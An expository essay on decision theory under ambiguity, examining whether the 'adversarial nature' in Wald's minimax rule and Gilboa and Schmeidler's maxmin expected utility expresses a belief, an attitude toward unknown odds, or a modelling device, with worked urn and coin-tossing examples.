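# Whether an Adversarial Nature Expresses Belief, Ambiguity Attitude or Modelling Convenience

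## What does it mean to choose as if nature were an opponent?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when the result depends on facts they do not know. Most of the subject assumes that the agent can assign a probability to every possibility. Some theories drop this assumption and have the agent choose as if an opponent, usually called "nature", settled the unknown facts in whatever way is worst for the agent, within stated limits. This imagined opponent is an *adversarial nature*. Abraham Wald brought it into statistics as the other player in a zero-sum game. Economists later used it to describe people who avoid unknown odds, and engineers use it to design controllers that tolerate errors in their models. In infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning agents, it is called Murphy.

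This opponent could stand for several things. The agent may expect a hostile world, or it may dislike not knowing the odds without expecting hostility. The opponent may also be just a step in a proof, with no bearing on the agent's psychology. The same formula fits all of these interpretations, so it needs to be explained first.

### Acts, states and priors

A *state* is one way the unknown facts could turn out, such as the colour of the ball that someone is about to draw from an urn. An *act* is anything the agent can choose, and for formal purposes it is just a rule that gives an outcome for each state. A *utility* function $u$ puts a number on how good each outcome is for the agent. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states. With a prior $p$ in hand, the expected utility of an act $f$ is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state:

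$$E_p(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

In the standard theory, which Leonard Savage put on an axiomatic footing in 1954, the agent has one prior and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, considered an agent with too little information to form a single prior. Such an agent keeps a whole set of them, the *prior set* $C$, and values each act by the lowest expected utility that any member of the set gives it:

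$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p(f)$$

The *maximin rule* is to choose the act with the highest $V(f)$. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preference. If $C$ has only one member, the rule reduces to Savage's. If $C$ contains every possible distribution, the agent judges each act only by its worst outcome. Between those extremes, the size of $C$ determines how much harm nature can do.

The *minimising prior* of an act is the member of $C$ that gives that act its lowest expected utility. The minimum in the formula comes after the choice of $f$, so different acts can have different minimising priors.

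### Two urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. The first urn holds 50 of each colour. The agent knows only that the second holds at least 30 of each, so the chance of drawing red from it is between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet names an urn and a colour, and yields 1 unit of utility if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour and 0 if it isn't.

| Bet | Expected utility if the second urn is 30% red | if 50% red | if 70% red | Minimum |
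|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either colour, first urn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red, second urn | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Black, second urn | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An agent that follows the maximin rule values a bet on the first urn at 0.5 and a bet on the second at 0.3, so it prefers the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black.

No single prior produces this pattern. Suppose the agent had a prior that gave red from the second urn probability $q$. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red requires $q < 0.5$, but preferring it for a bet on black requires $1 - q < 0.5$, which means $q > 0.5$. The probabilities of red and black must sum to 1, but the agent's values for the two bets on the second urn sum to only 0.6, even though one of those bets is sure to win.

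Ellsberg (1961) made a more extreme version of this example famous in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In that version the agent has no information about the second urn, so the chance of red can be anything from 0 to 1 and the maximin value of either bet on that urn drops to 0. The paradox only needs a range that extends both below and above one half. Ellsberg used the word *ambiguity* for uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. Other writers call it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. That name is a little unfair to Knight, who thought people form probability estimates even when the probabilities are unknown, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*.

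Many people do choose this way. Machina and Siniscalchi's survey covers subjects ranging from Yale undergraduates in 1961 to later samples of actuaries, executives and trade union leaders, and the preference for known odds recurs. It is not universal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which it was less common than its reputation suggests. It can also reverse. Machina and Siniscalchi report that Ellsberg's 1962 doctoral thesis conjectured that a significant number of people would prefer an unknown chance of a prize to a known 1-in-10 chance. Experimenters later found people preferring ambiguity about a small chance of escaping a loss. A maximin agent whose prior set includes probabilities below the known chance would never prefer the unknown one.

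The minimising prior changes with the bet the agent is considering. For a bet on red from the second urn, the prior makes that urn 30% red. For a bet on black, it makes the same urn 70% red, though neither the urn nor the evidence has changed. Machina and Siniscalchi show a starker case with Ellsberg's other example, a single urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The maximin agent values a bet on black as if none of the 60 were black, and a bet against black as if all of them were.

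An agent that simply believed the second urn to be 30% red would act quite differently. It would value a bet on black at 0.7 and go straight for the second urn. The maximin agent never does this. **Anyone who calls the worst case a belief therefore has to say why the belief follows the bet.**

Nature's choice makes no difference if the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in the second urn. If the chance of red is $p$, the agent's chance of winning is $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)$, which is one half whatever $p$ is. Every member of the prior set therefore ties for worst, and the coin-toss bet is worth 0.5, as much as a bet on the first urn. Howard Raiffa used a similar coin toss in 1961 to argue that Ellsberg's choosers were inconsistent. Here it shows only that the worst case is undefined until the bet is specified.

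### Belief, attitude or device

On the *belief reading*, the agent expects the worst case, or expects an opponent to bring it about. The first version has a problem, at least if the worst case is a fixed fact about the urn, because no fixed fact is worst for both bets. The second version avoids this problem. Suppose the agent thinks that somebody will see which colour it backs and then stock the urn against that colour. This single, coherent belief yields both preferences. The proof that no single prior fits them assumes that the urn's contents do not depend on the bet, which this agent denies.

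Choosing as if nature were an opponent can be reasonable, because in ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet often knows something or can arrange something. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that people form habits that serve them well where others can manipulate the odds, and then misapply them in the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that suspicion of this kind, suitably modelled, produces Ellsberg's pattern in a simple game whose players all have precise probabilities. A habit is weaker than a belief, though, since someone can hesitate to take a stranger's bet without thinking, on reflection, that the stranger is cheating.

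The belief reading would be less plausible if the agent still avoided the second urn after watching a machine fill and seal it before anyone named a colour. It would also be less plausible if the agent would pay nothing to keep its chosen colour secret, since secrecy is valuable against an opponent who reacts. Asking the agent how likely red is, without offering a bet, is a poor test, because someone who believes in a reactive opponent can answer "one half" when there is no bet for the opponent to react to.

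On the *attitude reading*, the minimum expresses dislike of ambiguity, not an expectation about the world. The agent thinks the second urn is somewhere between 30% and 70% red, has no opinion about where in that range, and lowers its valuation of the bet from 0.5 to 0.3 because it dislikes not knowing. Ellsberg described such people the same way: "Without actually expecting the worst, they choose to act as if" bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, more bluntly rejects the charge that a maximin agent is paranoid, because it mistakes the minimising prior for a genuine belief. The agent's belief is the whole set of priors, whichever bet it considers. Nehring does criticise the rule, but for the choices it leads to.

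The attitude reading explains how the prior can seem to move while the agent's beliefs stay the same. A different member of the same set of priors can be the worst one for a different bet. The evidence that would count against this reading is the opposite of the evidence that would count against its rival. If the agent lost all reluctance about the second urn once it was sure that nobody could tamper with it, a dislike of unknown odds would be a strange explanation, because the odds would be as unknown as before.

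Even if the attitude reading is right, it is risky to infer the agent's beliefs from the set $C$. Suppose two other agents know nothing about the second urn. One values a bet by giving weight 0.7 to its worst possible expected utility and 0.3 to its best, so a bet on red is worth $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$. The other follows a rule that Ellsberg proposed. It takes an even split as its best estimate, has 60% confidence in that estimate, and puts the remaining weight on the worst case, so the same bet is worth $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. Both agree with the original agent about every bet on the colour of a ball from the second urn, whatever the stakes, even though the original agent knows that the urn has at least 30 balls of each colour. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell how much of the discount came from ignorance and how much from dislike of ambiguity.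 Machina and Siniscalchi point out that, under the first rule, choices do not in general separately identify the weight on the worst case and the set of priors. Nehring argues more broadly that theorems that turn axioms on preference into a formula give a compact redescription of behaviour, but do not supply the psychological story that the formula suggests.

On the *device reading*, the adversary is a mathematical tool for finding options with a guaranteed minimum. By definition, $V(f)$ is no greater than $E_p(f)$ for any $p$ in $C$. So if the true distribution is in $C$, the agent's expected utility is at least $V(f)$, and the maximin rule picks the act with the highest such guarantee. "Nature will choose the worst prior" is then a vivid way of saying that the guarantee holds for every prior in the set. For the agent with the two urns, this means only that the first urn guarantees it 0.5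 and the second guarantees it 0.3, and implies nothing about its fears or distastes.

Gilboa and Schmeidler offered two interpretations of the same formula. The one they called "straightforward" extends the Bayesian picture of a person with one prior to a person with several. In the other, $C$ is the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, and their result bears on Wald's criterion.

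The agent's choices can't refute the device reading, because it is a claim about the modeller. It can be tested by looking at how the modeller uses the adversary. The reading holds if every use can be translated back into "for every prior in the set". But if the modeller treats the minimising prior as a forecast, for example by comparing it with the expectations people report in surveys, the adversary is no longer only a device.

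The belief reading is about what the agent expects, the attitude reading is about what it wants, and the device reading is about what the modeller is doing, so more than one can apply to the same case. A gambler may suspect whoever filled the second urn and also hate not knowing the odds, so that part of the drop from 0.5 to 0.3 is suspicion and part is distaste. But suspicion and distaste can't each account for the whole drop. An economist may also choose the minimum because it makes the mathematics tractable, and apply it to people whose distaste is real.

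How the adversary is interpreted determines whether the agent can be called mistaken, and about what. If the agent avoids the second urn because it expects tampering, and nobody is tampering, it has a false belief about the world. If it only dislikes unknown odds, it has no belief about an adversary to get wrong, but it can still be wrong that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the adversary is only a modelling device, a wrong range voids the guarantee, and whoever set the range made the error.

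## What did Wald mean by letting nature choose the worst case?

Abraham Wald recommended guarding against the worst case in 1939, six years before he described nature as an opponent. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds most of Wald's later theory already in the 1939 paper, including the minimax rule, though not always under the later names. Giocoli (2011) reports in *From Wald to Savage* that Wald thought a statistician who chooses not to rely on a prior might reasonably follow the minimax rule, which makes the greatest risk as small as possible.

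No opponent appears in that argument. Wald added one in 1945, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, so he could state and defend the rule without mentioning an opponent. He may already have had one in mind, since von Neumann had proved his minimax theorem in 1928 and Wald knew his work.

### From a statistical problem to a game

Wald's set-up starts with an unknown parameter $\theta$, such as the probability that a particular coin lands heads. The statistician runs an experiment whose result $X$ depends on $\theta$, and then takes an action. A *loss function* $L(\theta, a)$ says how costly action $a$ is when the true value is $\theta$. Before seeing any data, the statistician commits to a *decision function* $\delta$, which is a plan that assigns an action to every possible result. The *risk* of the plan is its expected loss for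 a given $\theta$:

$$R(\theta, \delta) = E_\theta\big[L(\theta, \delta(X))\big]$$

(Wald also added the cost of the experiment.) The expectation averages over the experiment's random outcomes while holding $\theta$ fixed, so each plan has a curve of risks, with one risk for each value of $\theta$. The curves of different plans usually cross, so no plan has the lowest risk at every $\theta$.

A statistician with a prior over $\theta$ can average each plan's risk curve and pick the plan with the lowest average, which Wald called a Bayes solution. The minimax solution, which needs no prior, is the plan whose curve has the lowest peak. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, point out that this peak is also the highest average risk any prior could give the plan. Wald's minimax rule is therefore the maximin rule with losses instead of utilities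 and a prior set that contains every distribution over $\theta$.

This becomes a zero-sum game if the statistician picks $\delta$, nature picks $\theta$, and nature's payoff is the risk while the statistician's is minus the risk. A prior is then a *mixed strategy* for nature, meaning that nature chooses $\theta$ by lottery. Giocoli quotes Wald's 1945 conclusion that a problem of inference "becomes identical with a zero sum two person game".

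The two problems are identical in form, but Wald did not think that nature had a player's motives. In his 1950 book he wrote that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk", because the statistician doesn't know nature's choice.

He was just as careful about priors. In a 1950 address he described them as "merely" mathematical tools for expressing results about decision rules, and said he did not assume that any prior actually existed. This matters because nature's half of the game's solution is a prior. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), Wald also used the game as a mathematical tool. He began with theorems about zero-sum games, applied them to statistical decisions, and showed that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. So Wald explicitly rejected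 the belief reading, at least if the belief is that nature means harm, and his practice fits the device reading.

### A coin tossed n times

Suppose a statistician tosses a coin $n$ times, counts the heads $X$, and estimates the probability of heads $\theta$ under squared-error loss. The obvious estimate is the average $X/n$. Its risk is $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, which is highest for a fair coin, at $1/(4n)$.

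The statistician can lower that peak by pulling the estimate towards one half. One way is to pretend to have seen $2a$ earlier tosses, half of them heads, and announce

$$\delta_a = \frac{X + a}{n + 2a}$$

The number of heads has variance $n\theta(1-\theta)$, and the average value of $\delta_a$ misses $\theta$ by $a(1-2\theta)/(n+2a)$. The risk is the variance of the estimate plus the square of that miss:

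$$R(\theta, \delta_a) = \frac{n\theta(1-\theta) + a^2(1-2\theta)^2}{(n+2a)^2} = \frac{a^2 + (n - 4a^2)\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(n+2a)^2}$$

The second form uses the fact that $(1-2\theta)^2 = 1 - 4\theta(1-\theta)$. If $a = \sqrt{n}/2$, the term containing $\theta$ vanishes and the risk is the same for every coin:

$$\delta^* = \frac{X + \sqrt{n}/2}{n + \sqrt{n}}, \qquad R(\theta, \delta^*) = \frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

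For four tosses, $\delta^*$ is $(X+1)/6$ and its risk is 1/36. The plain average has a maximum risk of 1/16.

| Estimate from four tosses | Risk if the coin is fair | if $\theta = 0.1$ | if it has two heads | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| $X/4$ | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.063 |
| $(X+1)/6$ | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Wald's theory uses a prior to show that no other plan has a lower maximum risk than $\delta^*$. The distribution Beta$(a,a)$ has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{a-1}$. It is symmetric around one half and becomes more concentrated there as $a$ grows. By Bayes's theorem, $\delta_a$ has the lowest average risk under Beta$(a,a)$. When $a = \sqrt{n}/2$, this estimate is $\delta^*$. If a rival plan had a lower maximum risk than $\delta^*$, its average risk under this prior would also be lower, which is impossible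 because $\delta^*$ already has the lowest average. So $\delta^*$ is the minimax estimate.

The same prior solves nature's side of the game, in which nature announces a prior and the statistician then chooses the best response. The statistician can use $\delta^*$, which has expected loss $1/(4(1+\sqrt{n})^2)$ under every prior, so the best response never has a higher expected loss than that. If nature announces Beta$(\sqrt{n}/2, \sqrt{n}/2)$, the best response has exactly that expected loss. This is therefore the *least favourable prior*, the prior against which the best response has the highest expected loss.

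This differs from the minimising prior of a particular option, though the two are easy to confuse. For the plain average, the worst nature could do is supply a fair coin every time, but a statistician who knew this would do best to say "one half" and lose nothing. For $\delta^*$ every prior is equally bad, just as every member of the prior set tied for the coin-toss bet on Ellsberg's urn.

For four tosses, the least favourable prior is the uniform distribution, Beta(1,1). For a hundred tosses it is Beta(5,5), which puts about 47% of the probability on biases between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 20% under the uniform prior. For ten thousand tosses it is Beta(50,50), so nature almost always chooses a coin that is close to fair. Other priors with the same first $n+1$ moments are also least favourable, because only those moments affect the statistician's average risk. But they all have variance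 $1/(4(1+\sqrt{n}))$, so no prior is least favourable for both four tosses and a hundred.

Nature's choice also depends on the loss function. Suppose the loss is the squared error divided by $\theta(1-\theta)$, so that errors matter more for very lopsided coins. Then the plain average has a constant risk of $1/n$ and is the best response to the uniform prior, so it is the minimax estimate, and the uniform prior is least favourable for every $n$. A statistician who plans a hundred tosses and switches from squared error to this loss therefore changes nature's choice from Beta(5,5) to the uniform prior without learning anything about the coin.

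Neither prior makes sense as a belief about the coin. **How often someone plans to toss a coin is not evidence about its bias, and neither is how much they would mind being wrong.**

### An opponent who knows the plan

A defender of the belief reading can reply, as with the urns, that a real opponent would adapt in this way. Suppose a coin-maker knows that the statistician will toss the coin $n$ times, knows the loss function, and receives whatever the statistician loses. If the coin-maker expects the statistician to play well, he has no better strategy than drawing the bias from Beta$(\sqrt{n}/2, \sqrt{n}/2)$. The statistician's prior should then change with $n$, since the coin-maker's strategy does.

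A belief in such a coin-maker has to be quite elaborate, though. The coin-maker must know the number of tosses and the loss function before choosing the coin's bias. If the statistician takes a coin from a pocket and only then decides on a hundred tosses instead of four, the coin-maker must have foreseen that decision. And if two statisticians share one coin and use squared error, but one plans four tosses and the other a hundred, each must think that the coin-maker was targeting their own experiment, and at most one of them can be right.

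In the coin example, the statistician can also gain by keeping the sample size secret from such an opponent. Suppose the coin-maker expects four tosses and uses the uniform prior, but the statistician secretly makes a hundred. The best response is then $(X+1)/102$, with an average risk of 1/612. If the coin-maker had known the plan, the statistician could have done no better than 1/484, so secrecy cuts the expected loss by about a fifth. A statistician who uses $\delta^*$ for its guarantee expects to lose 1/484 either way, and so gains nothing from secrecy.

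Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, distinguished these two kinds of nature in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He compares the element of chance in the universe to St. Augustine's "negative evil" of incompleteness, and contrasts it with the "positive malicious evil of the Manichaeans", whose religion set an evil power against a good one. A Manichaean devil plots against us, while an Augustinian devil is only disorder and our own ignorance. The coin-maker is a Manichaean devil, but an ordinary coin is an Augustinian one, since its bias may be hard to discover but won't change just because somebody has planned a longer experiment. Wald describes an Augustinian nature when he says that nature hardly wishes to maximise the risk, yet the least favourable prior is the one a Manichaean nature would choose.

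### How early readers took the fiction

Robbins (1951), in a review of *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated Wald's two kinds of solution as extremes of optimism and pessimism in the statistician's attitude toward nature. Robbins expected most statisticians to fall somewhere in between, with vague feelings about which values of $\theta$ were common, and suspected that they would have little interest in minimax solutions.

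His example was the coin. At a hundred tosses, $\delta^*$ has a lower risk than the plain average only if the bias is between about 0.29 and 0.71. At a bias of 0.1, the plain average has less than half the risk of $\delta^*$. Robbins overstated the case when he wrote that, for large $n$, the ratio of the plain average's risk to the minimax risk is near zero except in a small interval around one half. The ratio actually approaches $4\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0.36 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.75 at a bias of 0.25. But he was right that the region where the minimax estimate has the lower risk keeps shrinking as $n$ grows, and that the difference there is very small. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure* gives the same general warning, that a plan with a slightly higher maximum risk can be the more reasonable choice.

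Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, reviewed Wald's book in 1951. In the review, which Giocoli describes in detail, he asked which quantity should define the worst case. Savage thought that if the worst case meant the lowest income, the rule was "ultra-pessimistic" and could make evidence useless.

For example, suppose act A yields −100 in a bad state of the world and 0 in a good one, while act B yields −101 in the bad state and 10 in the good one. Always choosing A guarantees at least −100. The agent could instead run a test that is right 99% of the time, and choose B only when the test indicates the good state. In the bad state the test would be wrong 1% of the time, which would lower the expected income to −100.01. An agent who looks only at the lowest expected income therefore ignores the test, and would ignore any better test that could still make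 this mistake.

Savage's alternative was to measure loss by how far an act falls short of the best act for the same state, now called *regret*. Always choosing A then has a maximum regret of 10, while following the test has a maximum of 0.1, so the agent follows the test. In the coin problem the two measures coincide, because a perfect estimate loses nothing. Where they differ, the belief reading is harder to maintain. An opponent who wants the agent to be poor is at least familiar, but under regret the agent would have to believe in an opponent who will pass up a chance to make it poorer in order to make its choice look worse in hindsight.

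Savage also offered a justification of minimax that involves no opponent. An individual, he thought, always has some probabilities to go on, but the members of a group may disagree about them. The minimax rule is a compromise under which "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". He developed this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Armstrong and colleagues explain that if every prior has a supporter in the group, the highest average risk any member expects equals the plan's maximum risk. The member who expects the highest risk therefore takes the adversary's place. In the coin problem with a hundred tosses, every member expects to lose 1/484 under $\delta^*$, whatever their prior.

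Savage thought a group might accept this compromise if the maximum risk was small, but he did not expect every group to do so. The members also have to commit to it in advance. If the coin lands heads 90 times, $\delta^*$ gives an estimate of 0.864, but a member who started with a uniform prior would now prefer 0.892 and want to withdraw. By 1961 Savage had given up on the wider project and called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

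John Milnor took a more abstract approach. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a research memorandum whose published version appeared in 1954, compared rules for playing against nature by the axioms they satisfy. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) set out an axiom of this kind, *bonus invariance*: if nature adds the same amount to every option's payoff in one state, the recommended option should not change. Wald's rule violates it. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, has a payoff table that can show why:

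| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Minimum | State 2 with a bonus of 3 | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The maximin rule picks the first option before the bonus is added and the second option afterwards, although the agent would receive the bonus in State 2 either way. Randomising doesn't remove the problem, because the best mixture chooses the first option three times in four before the bonus and never after it.

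This axiom separates a fixed belief about the states from a belief in an opponent. If the agent has fixed probabilities for the two states, the bonus raises the expected value of both options equally and can't change their order. If an opponent picks the state, the bonus makes State 2 less harmful to the agent, so the agent should expect State 1 more often and prepare for it. Violating the axiom is a mistake for an agent that thinks the state is already settled, but sensible for one facing an opponent. Savage's regret rule has a different weakness. According to the slides, adding a new option can reverse the rule's ranking of two existing ones. Giocoli notes that Savage did not consider this a paradox for a group, since a new option that some members like can lead to a different compromise.

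Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa brought these rules together in *Games and Decisions* (1957). In Giocoli's summary, they classified decisions by how much the agent knows. The classification runs from *risk*, where the agent has probabilities or acts as if it had them, to *complete ignorance*, where it has no information about the state. They put Savage's theory in between, under partial ignorance. The classification does not depend on whether nature is hostile.

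That fits the reason Wald gave, but the least favourable prior still doesn't describe ignorance. A person who knew nothing about a coin would have no reason to put nearly half the probability on the middle fifth of the possible biases, as Beta(5,5) does.

### What the guarantee leaves open

On the device reading, none of this is a problem, because the least favourable prior is only a step in proving a bound. A statistician who tosses a coin a hundred times and uses $\delta^*$ has an expected squared error of 1/484 however the coin got its bias, even if a malicious coin-maker chose it. The bound assumes that the tosses are independent, the coin's bias stays the same throughout, and the loss is squared error. Infra-Bayesian theory is meant to give similar guarantees for agents that learn.

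Having a bound is not enough reason to choose $\delta^*$, because the plain average has one too, of 1/400. The bound for $\delta^*$ is lower, but the plain average has lower risk for any coin with a bias below 0.29 or above 0.71. To prefer $\delta^*$, the statistician needs some reason to care more about the peak of the risk curve than about the rest of it.

Sniedovich gives a more extreme case, in which one option pays 3 in each of ten scenarios and another pays between 2 and 900, with an average of about 450. The maximin rule picks the option that always pays 3. Sniedovich concludes that the rule makes sense when it makes sense to rank options by their worst cases, which is true but leaves open when that is.

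Wald's appeal to ignorance can't by itself justify assuming the worst case. A statistician who has no idea what nature will choose has no more reason to act as if nature were hostile than as if it were kind. Believing in an opponent would be a reason, and so would disliking unknown odds, but Wald disclaimed the belief and, in the passages Giocoli quotes, did not appeal to the dislike.

Savage gave a more modest reason in his 1954 book. Someone may not know their own mind well enough to trust a calculation of expected loss, yet be sure that a particular act can't lose more than some small amount. That is a good reason to choose an act with a low bound on its loss, though not necessarily the lowest available.

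Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann had proposed a rule along these lines in 1952, in a passage that Sniedovich quotes. The statistician limits how far a plan's maximum risk may exceed the minimax risk, then uses a guessed prior to choose among the remaining plans. With a hundred tosses and a limit of 1/400, a statistician who suspects the coin is very lopsided can use the plain average. The choice then rests mainly on the statistician's belief about the coin, and the adversary only limits the damage if that belief is wrong.

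## Is the worst case in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory a belief or an attitude?

Wald recommended the minimax rule to statisticians without a prior, but ignorance alone did not justify it. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler instead asked what preferences an agent must have if it values every act by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors. They answered with a theorem, circulated in 1986 and published in 1989, whose conditions include a liking for hedges. Because the theorem derives the set and the minimum together from the agent's preferences, it is hard to tell how much of the agent's caution comes from belief, as the set of priors suggests, and how much from taste, as the liking for hedges suggests.

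### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler borrow their setting from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann. An act gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state, instead of a definite outcome, so we can mix two acts state by state. For the second urn from earlier, which has at least 30 balls of each colour, an equal mixture of a bet on red and a bet on black gives a 50% chance of winning, like the coin toss, however many of the balls are red.

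Four of the six axioms are standard. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive. No act is so good or so bad that mixing in any amount of it, however small, reverses a strict preference. If one act gives at least as good a lottery as another in every state, the agent likes it at least as much. The agent strictly prefers at least one act to another.

The fifth axiom, *certainty independence*, weakens the independence axiom of the standard theory. Under the standard axiom, an agent that prefers $f$ to $g$ must also prefer a mixture of $f$ with any third act $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ with $h$. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black from the urn. If it mixes each of them equally with a bet on black, independence requires it to stay indifferent. But mixing red with black removes the ambiguity, while mixing black with black leaves the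 bet on black unchanged, so an agent that dislikes ambiguity might prefer the first mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when $h$ is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state and so can't hedge anything.

The sixth axiom is *uncertainty aversion*. If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.

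An agent's preferences satisfy all six axioms if and only if there are a non-constant utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set of priors $C$ such that the agent ranks acts by their maximin value, $V(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p(f)$. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) The preferences determine $C$ uniquely and determine $u$ except for its zero point and unit.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof constructs the priors from the agent's preferences, without asking the agent what it believes. Certainty independence implies that doubling an act's utilities doubles its value, and that adding a constant to them adds the same constant to its value. Uncertainty aversion implies that a half-and-half mixture is worth at least the average of its parts. Given these properties, Gilboa and Schmeidler find for each act a prior that gives the act exactly the value the agent puts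 on it, and gives no other act less than the agent does. $C$ is the smallest closed, convex set that contains these minimising priors. In the urn example, the bet on red contributes the prior with 30% red, the bet on black contributes the one with 70% red, and convexity adds every prior in between.

Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) state in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* that the set of priors $C$ has only one member if mixing two equally good acts half and half never makes the agent better off. Having several priors therefore can't be distinguished from liking to hedge by looking at the agent's behaviour.

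The theorem also holds in reverse, so anyone who values acts by a minimum of this kind satisfies the axioms, whatever their reason. A gambler convinced that someone will stock the urn against the chosen colour satisfies them, and so does one who just hates not knowing the odds. Satisfying the axioms is therefore no evidence against the belief reading, even though one axiom is called "uncertainty aversion".

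### What the authors thought the set stood for

In the 1986 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler offer "one conceivable explanation" of the choices Ellsberg described. The chooser considers a whole set of priors possible and, being averse to uncertainty, judges each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. The formula is now usually read this way, with the set representing the agent's beliefs and the minimum representing its attitude to the uncertainty they leave.

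Schmeidler also started from a question about belief. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, he compared a coin that extensive tests had shown to be fair with a coin about which nothing was known. A Bayesian would probably give even odds for both, but for the second coin only "with a shrug of one's shoulders". Schmeidler wanted a theory that distinguished these two states of mind, and he was not trying to explain Ellsberg's results.

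By 2011, however, Gilboa no longer held that the set had to represent what the agent knows. He and Marinacci discuss the complaint that the rule is "almost paranoid" because it has the agent assume that nature will choose a probability to spite it. They reply that the axioms only describe behaviour, so a small set may come from good information or from a mild dislike of uncertainty. Someone who bets on a coin as if heads had a probability of 0.5 may know that the coin is fair, or may have no idea whether it is and not mind the uncertainty. Gilboa and Marinacci conclude that information and attitude are "inextricably intertwined" in $C$.

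They also consider the case where $C$ is simply the set of probabilities that fit the available information. Their survey opens with John, a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites and gets answers from 25% to 53%. If $C$ is that whole range, John will value going without insurance as if his risk were 53%. Nothing on the websites makes 53% more credible than 25%, so he can't have learned from them that his risk is 53%. The minimum must then express an attitude, which Gilboa and Marinacci accept is extreme.

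### Putting the information into the model

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues object in *Attitude toward imprecise information* (2008) that nothing in the theorem supports reading $C$ as belief, because "the information the decision maker possesses is not part of the model". The urn story motivates the theory, but the mathematics contains only acts and preferences.

They add the information explicitly. Their agent ranks pairs $(P, f)$, where $P$ is a set of probability distributions and $f$ is an act. Someone tells the agent that the true distribution is in $P$. It can then compare the same bet under different information, such as a bet on black when exactly half the balls are black and a bet on black when any proportion is possible. Axioms like Gilboa and Schmeidler's lead to the value

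$$U(P, f) = \min_{p \in \varphi(P)} E_p(f)$$

where $\varphi(P)$ is the set that the agent actually uses. Two more axioms connect it to $P$. When the information is a single distribution, the agent cares only about the resulting odds of each outcome. And if $f$ is at least as good as $g$ under every distribution in $P$ taken singly, it is at least as good under $P$ as a whole. Together these axioms ensure that $\varphi(P)$ lies inside $P$.

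In a special case, the agent shrinks $P$ towards its centre, to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original width. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it takes the worst case over all of $P$, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ it uses only the central distribution. This is essentially Ellsberg's rule, described earlier, with the central distribution as the best estimate.

Suppose Ann knows that the second urn holds at least 30 balls of each colour and has $\varepsilon = 1$. Bob knows nothing about the urn and has $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Both use the range from 0.3 to 0.7 and value a bet on red at 0.3. If Bob then learns what Ann knows, his range shrinks to 0.42 to 0.58 and his valuation rises to 0.42, while Ann's stays at 0.3. An observer who controls their information can therefore see that Ann dislikes imprecise information more than Bob does. Gajdos and colleagues prove that such comparisons don't require the two people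 to have the same attitude to ordinary risk.

The method works only if people believe what they are told and add nothing to it. Bob may have started with the narrower range because he thinks urns with only one colour are rare. That would be a belief, but in the model it would be part of $\varphi$, along with his attitude. Gajdos and colleagues themselves describe $\varphi(P)$ as including how a person processes information as well as attitude.

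Nehring raises a different objection, that there is no neutral centre to shrink towards. In an example from Gajdos and colleagues, one urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportion, and another contains yellow, blue, green and red balls in unknown proportion. The central distribution gives black a probability of 1/2 and red 1/4. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a bet on black is worth 0.3 and a bet on red 0.15, although the agent knows only that each chance is somewhere between 0 and 1. Gajdos and colleagues allow for this difference. Nehring thinks such choices do not respond to the agent's belief, because they depend on how someone lists the possibilities. An agent with $\varepsilon = 1$ avoids the problem because it values both bets at zero.

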